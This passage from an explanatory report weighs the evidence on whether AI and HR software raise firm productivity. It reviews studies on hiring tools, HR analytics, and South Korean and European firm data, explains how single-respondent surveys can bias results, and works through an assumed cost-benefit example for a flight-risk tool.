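Losses elsewhere can also cancel a gain, as at the grocery chain where quits fell but sales did not rise. Time savings improve a firm's financial results only if the firm uses the time for something valuable or pays for fewer hours.

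A firm may benefit less from a hiring tool if its competitors adopt it too. A call centre that gets better at spotting good applicants can hire them before its rivals do. If its rivals buy the same software, they may all make offers to the same people, and the benefit may go to those people as higher pay. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied 156 employers that screened applicants through a single supplier, pymetrics. Its algorithms recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants for each position, so these employers still had plenty of people to choose from. They would compete much more directly if the tool recommended only the top 5%.

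Widespread adoption also makes the effect harder to study, because few firms without the tools are left for comparison. In a survey of 500 major South Korean companies, 41.2% officially used AI tools in HR and another 45.5% used them unofficially, according to MLex's *Nearly 90% of top South Korean firms use AI in personnel management* (2025).

Finally, some gains depend on changes that software can't make. A program that identifies the best sales staff won't achieve much if managers never read its reports and the firm pays everyone the same.

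### Software, analytics and performance pay

*Three-Way Complementarities* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2012) tested whether human capital management (HCM) software is worth more when a firm also changes how it measures and pays people. HCM software helps a firm manage employees' performance and give them feedback based on data. The study combined 11 years of data on HCM software adoption with a survey of pay and HR analytics practices at 189 firms.

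In their theory, performance pay works badly if the firm can't measure performance, and better measurement does little good if nothing depends on the results. The software, the analytics and the pay scheme should therefore raise productivity more together than separately.

The data fit this theory. NYU Stern's *New Research Offers 3-Part Solution to Increase Worker Productivity*, a press release about the study, reports that firms with human capital management (HCM) software were 6% more productive and those with the full system 16%. The software helped less when firms adopted it alone.

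Productive firms may be more likely to buy software. Aral and colleagues tested this using the delay between buying a system and switching it on, which can last years. If success had led firms to buy the software, their productivity should already have been higher at the time of purchase. Instead, it rose when the software went live. This is good evidence against simple reverse causality, but a firm may also retrain managers or reorganise jobs when it switches a system on, and the timing can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the software.

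The size of the effect is also doubtful. Aral and colleagues considered their estimates quite large and suspected that the most productive firms had other useful practices missing from the data. The sample is small for studying combinations of practices. If each of the three practices is present or absent, there are eight possible combinations, with an average of 24 firms in each.

An earlier version, *Testing Three-Way Complementarities* (2009), separated two possible benefits of performance pay, making employees work harder and attracting better ones. Attracting better employees entirely explained why the combination worked. Some of the gain may therefore have come at the expense of other employers, since firms can't all attract the best workers.

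Aral and colleagues submitted their paper in 2010, long before employers could buy an AI interviewer based on a large language model. HCM software gave managers information about performance, whereas today's tools may also talk with applicants or predict who will quit. The term "HR analytics" can mislead, because Aral and colleagues called this part of the system "monitoring" in the 2009 version. The finding that software needs suitable pay and management may well still hold, but an employer shouldn't expect a 6% or 16% gain from a flight-risk model.

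Combining HR practices has an advantage even without AI. *The Suite Smell of Success* linked official surveys of over 1,500 New Zealand firms in 2001 and 2005 to data on their performance. Sets of complementary HR practices raised productivity and wages, while the effect on turnover depended on the practices. Because workers received part of the gain as higher wages, a study of profits alone would understate it.

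### What the accounts show about AI in general

Recent studies that use accounts or official records usually count a firm as an adopter if it uses AI for anything, so a manufacturer that inspects car parts with AI counts even if its HR department uses none. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at hiring, using data on New Jersey employers, but it studied how employers used AI rather than whether it improved their results.

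The closest recent evidence comes from *How Many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms to Realize Productivity Effects*, a preliminary paper by an economist at the Bank of Korea (Nam, 2025). Nam used a survey that covered 14,546 South Korean firms in 2023, 924 of which had adopted AI. Value added per worker was 35% higher at adopters than at other firms. But adopters were also larger, and the link between AI and productivity was no longer significant once Nam accounted for size, age, industry and assets. Nam also compared firms before and after they adopted AI and found no significant effect on productivity up to five years later.

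Nam also found that firms using AI for "organizational management" or marketing strategy were significantly more productive, while those using it for product development, production or sales were not. Organisational management probably includes some HR, but it could also cover budgeting or planning.

The link disappeared when Nam looked only at the more productive half of firms. Nam took this as a sign that the link may reflect which firms adopt AI rather than an effect of AI. That check is weaker than it seems, because choosing firms by their productivity narrows the differences Nam was trying to explain. It also leaves fewer firms to compare, so even a real effect might have lost statistical significance.

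Other studies give mixed results for AI in general. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) examines European firms and, according to the summary in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), found a rise in labour productivity of about 4%, concentrated in large firms and attributed to more capital per worker. According to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), Calvino and Fontanelli found that French users of AI were more productive largely because firms that were already productive adopted it, except where firms developed AI themselves. The French result isn't about HR, but most employers buy their HR software, so it is a reason for caution about suppliers' claims.

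The same review cites Alekseeva and others, who inferred AI adoption from the skills listed in firms' job advertisements. AI aimed at management was associated with faster growth in revenue and investment, but AI in general had no robust link to labour productivity. Growing firms advertise more jobs of every kind, so the growth may have come before the AI adoption. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that deeper adoption was not consistently associated with higher revenue per employee among large American companies.

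Asking only whether a firm uses a technology may also hide its effect. *Big Data and Firm-Level Productivity* (2025), which used official Dutch and German data, found that a yes-or-no measure of use did not capture the link between big data analytics and productivity. The same could easily be true of AI in HR.

### When one manager rates both

Studies of HR analytics often rely on surveys. McCartney and Fu, in *Bridging the gap*, used data from 155 Irish organisations to examine how HR analytics can affect organisational performance. Chong (2026), in *Dataset on Determinants of Human Resource Analytics Adoption and Operational Performance*, collected one response from each of 154 Malaysian firms about their HR analytics and operational performance. All of these firms had already adopted HR analytics, so the data can't show how they compare with firms that hadn't.

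Relying on one person per firm can also make the technology look useful even if it does nothing. A manager who is generally pleased with her employer may rate both its technology and its performance highly, while a frustrated manager at another firm rates both poorly.

Suppose that a share m of the variation in each rating comes from the manager's general outlook, and that the rest reflects the truth. If outlook is unrelated to the truth, then

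observed correlation = m + (1 − m) × true correlation

If m is 0.2 and the true correlation is zero, the survey will show a correlation of 0.20. With 154 firms, a correlation that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so it would count as significant on a standard test. Surveying more firms would make the false result look even more certain. Random mistakes in the answers would weaken the correlation, but they wouldn't reliably cancel the bias.

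Researchers can avoid much of this problem by taking performance figures from the firm's accounts, or by asking one person about the software and another about the firm's performance.

Managers' survey answers may reveal little about AI's effect on productivity. In a Korea Labor Institute survey (김, 2026, *사업체의 AI 도입 현황 및 영향에 대한 탐색적 분석*), managers at 28.9% of workplaces with AI said it had raised workers' productivity, 5.8% said it had lowered it and 55.7% didn't know. At a similar share of workplaces without AI, 27.8%, managers predicted a rise over the next ten years. Some adopters may therefore have been reporting their expectations of AI rather than measured results.

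The brief also compares sales per worker, after inflation, at workplaces that adopted AI in 2023 and workplaces that never did.

| Sales per worker (million won) | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI in 2023 | 633 | 626 | 620 |
| Never adopted AI | 398 | 439 | 452 |
| Adopters' lead | 59% | 43% | 37% |

Adopters' productivity lead over non-adopters shrank, but most of the decline came before they adopted AI, so AI can't have caused that part. For workplaces that belong to a larger company, the figures also cover the whole company, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. The figures don't show that AI harmed productivity, but they don't support the managers who said it had helped either. Using the same survey, 이경희 and others (2025) compared adopters with non-adopters over time and found no significant effect on labour productivity.

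### What is a fall in turnover worth?

An employer can at least work out what a tool would have to achieve to pay for itself. In an example where every figure is assumed, a firm has 1,000 workers, 300 of whom quit each year. It buys a flight-risk tool, which flags 400 people over the year. Managers talk to each of them and offer help, such as training or a change of shift.

| Item | Value per year |
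|---|---|
| 30 fewer quits (10%), each saving $6,000 in hiring, training and lost output | +$180,000 |
| Software, at $5 per worker per month | −$60,000 |
| HR staff's time to run it | −$25,000 |
| Talks with 400 flagged workers, at $50 each in working time | −$20,000 |
| Help for the same 400 workers, at $150 each | −$60,000 |
| Net gain | +$15,000 |

The last two deductions include the cost of errors. If 30 people stay because of the talks and the help, the other 370 would have made the same decision anyway. The firm spends $55,500 on help and $18,500 on talks for those 370.

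The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Worse case | Net result | Better case | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in quits | 0% | −$165,000 | 20% | +$195,000 |
| Saving per quit prevented | $3,000 | −$75,000 | $12,000 | +$195,000 |
| Software price per worker per month | $10 | −$45,000 | $2.50 | +$45,000 |
| Cost of help per flagged worker | $300 | −$45,000 | $75 | +$45,000 |
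| Staff time, including talks | $90,000 | −$30,000 | $22,500 | +$37,500 |

Whether a flight-risk tool saves money depends mostly on how many quits it prevents and how much the firm saves on each. A firm can estimate the saving from its own records of recruitment, training and vacancies, but it can't look up the fall in quits, because nobody seems to have measured that for a flight-risk tool in a randomised trial. If the tool prevents no quits, it loses money however expensive each quit is.

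Even a 10% fall in quits doesn't justify buying the software if managers could achieve most of it without it. Suppose they could cut quits by 8% by choosing whom to talk to themselves, with the same number of talks and the same help. The software would then prevent only six more quits, worth $36,000. Buying and running it costs $85,000, so the firm would be $49,000 worse off than if it had relied on its managers alone. The software breaks even only if it prevents about 14 more quits a year than managers would without it.

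The firm would find it hard to tell whether it had reached that number, because with about 300 quits a year, the total can easily change by 20 from one year to the next by chance. A randomised comparison between sites would give a better answer.

The firm's spending may also fall by less than the estimated saving. If its recruiters are on fixed salaries, 30 fewer vacancies give them more time but don't reduce the wage bill. Even the best cases in the table would be hard to see in the firm's accounts. If revenue is $50 million, a gain of $195,000 is only about 0.4% of revenue.
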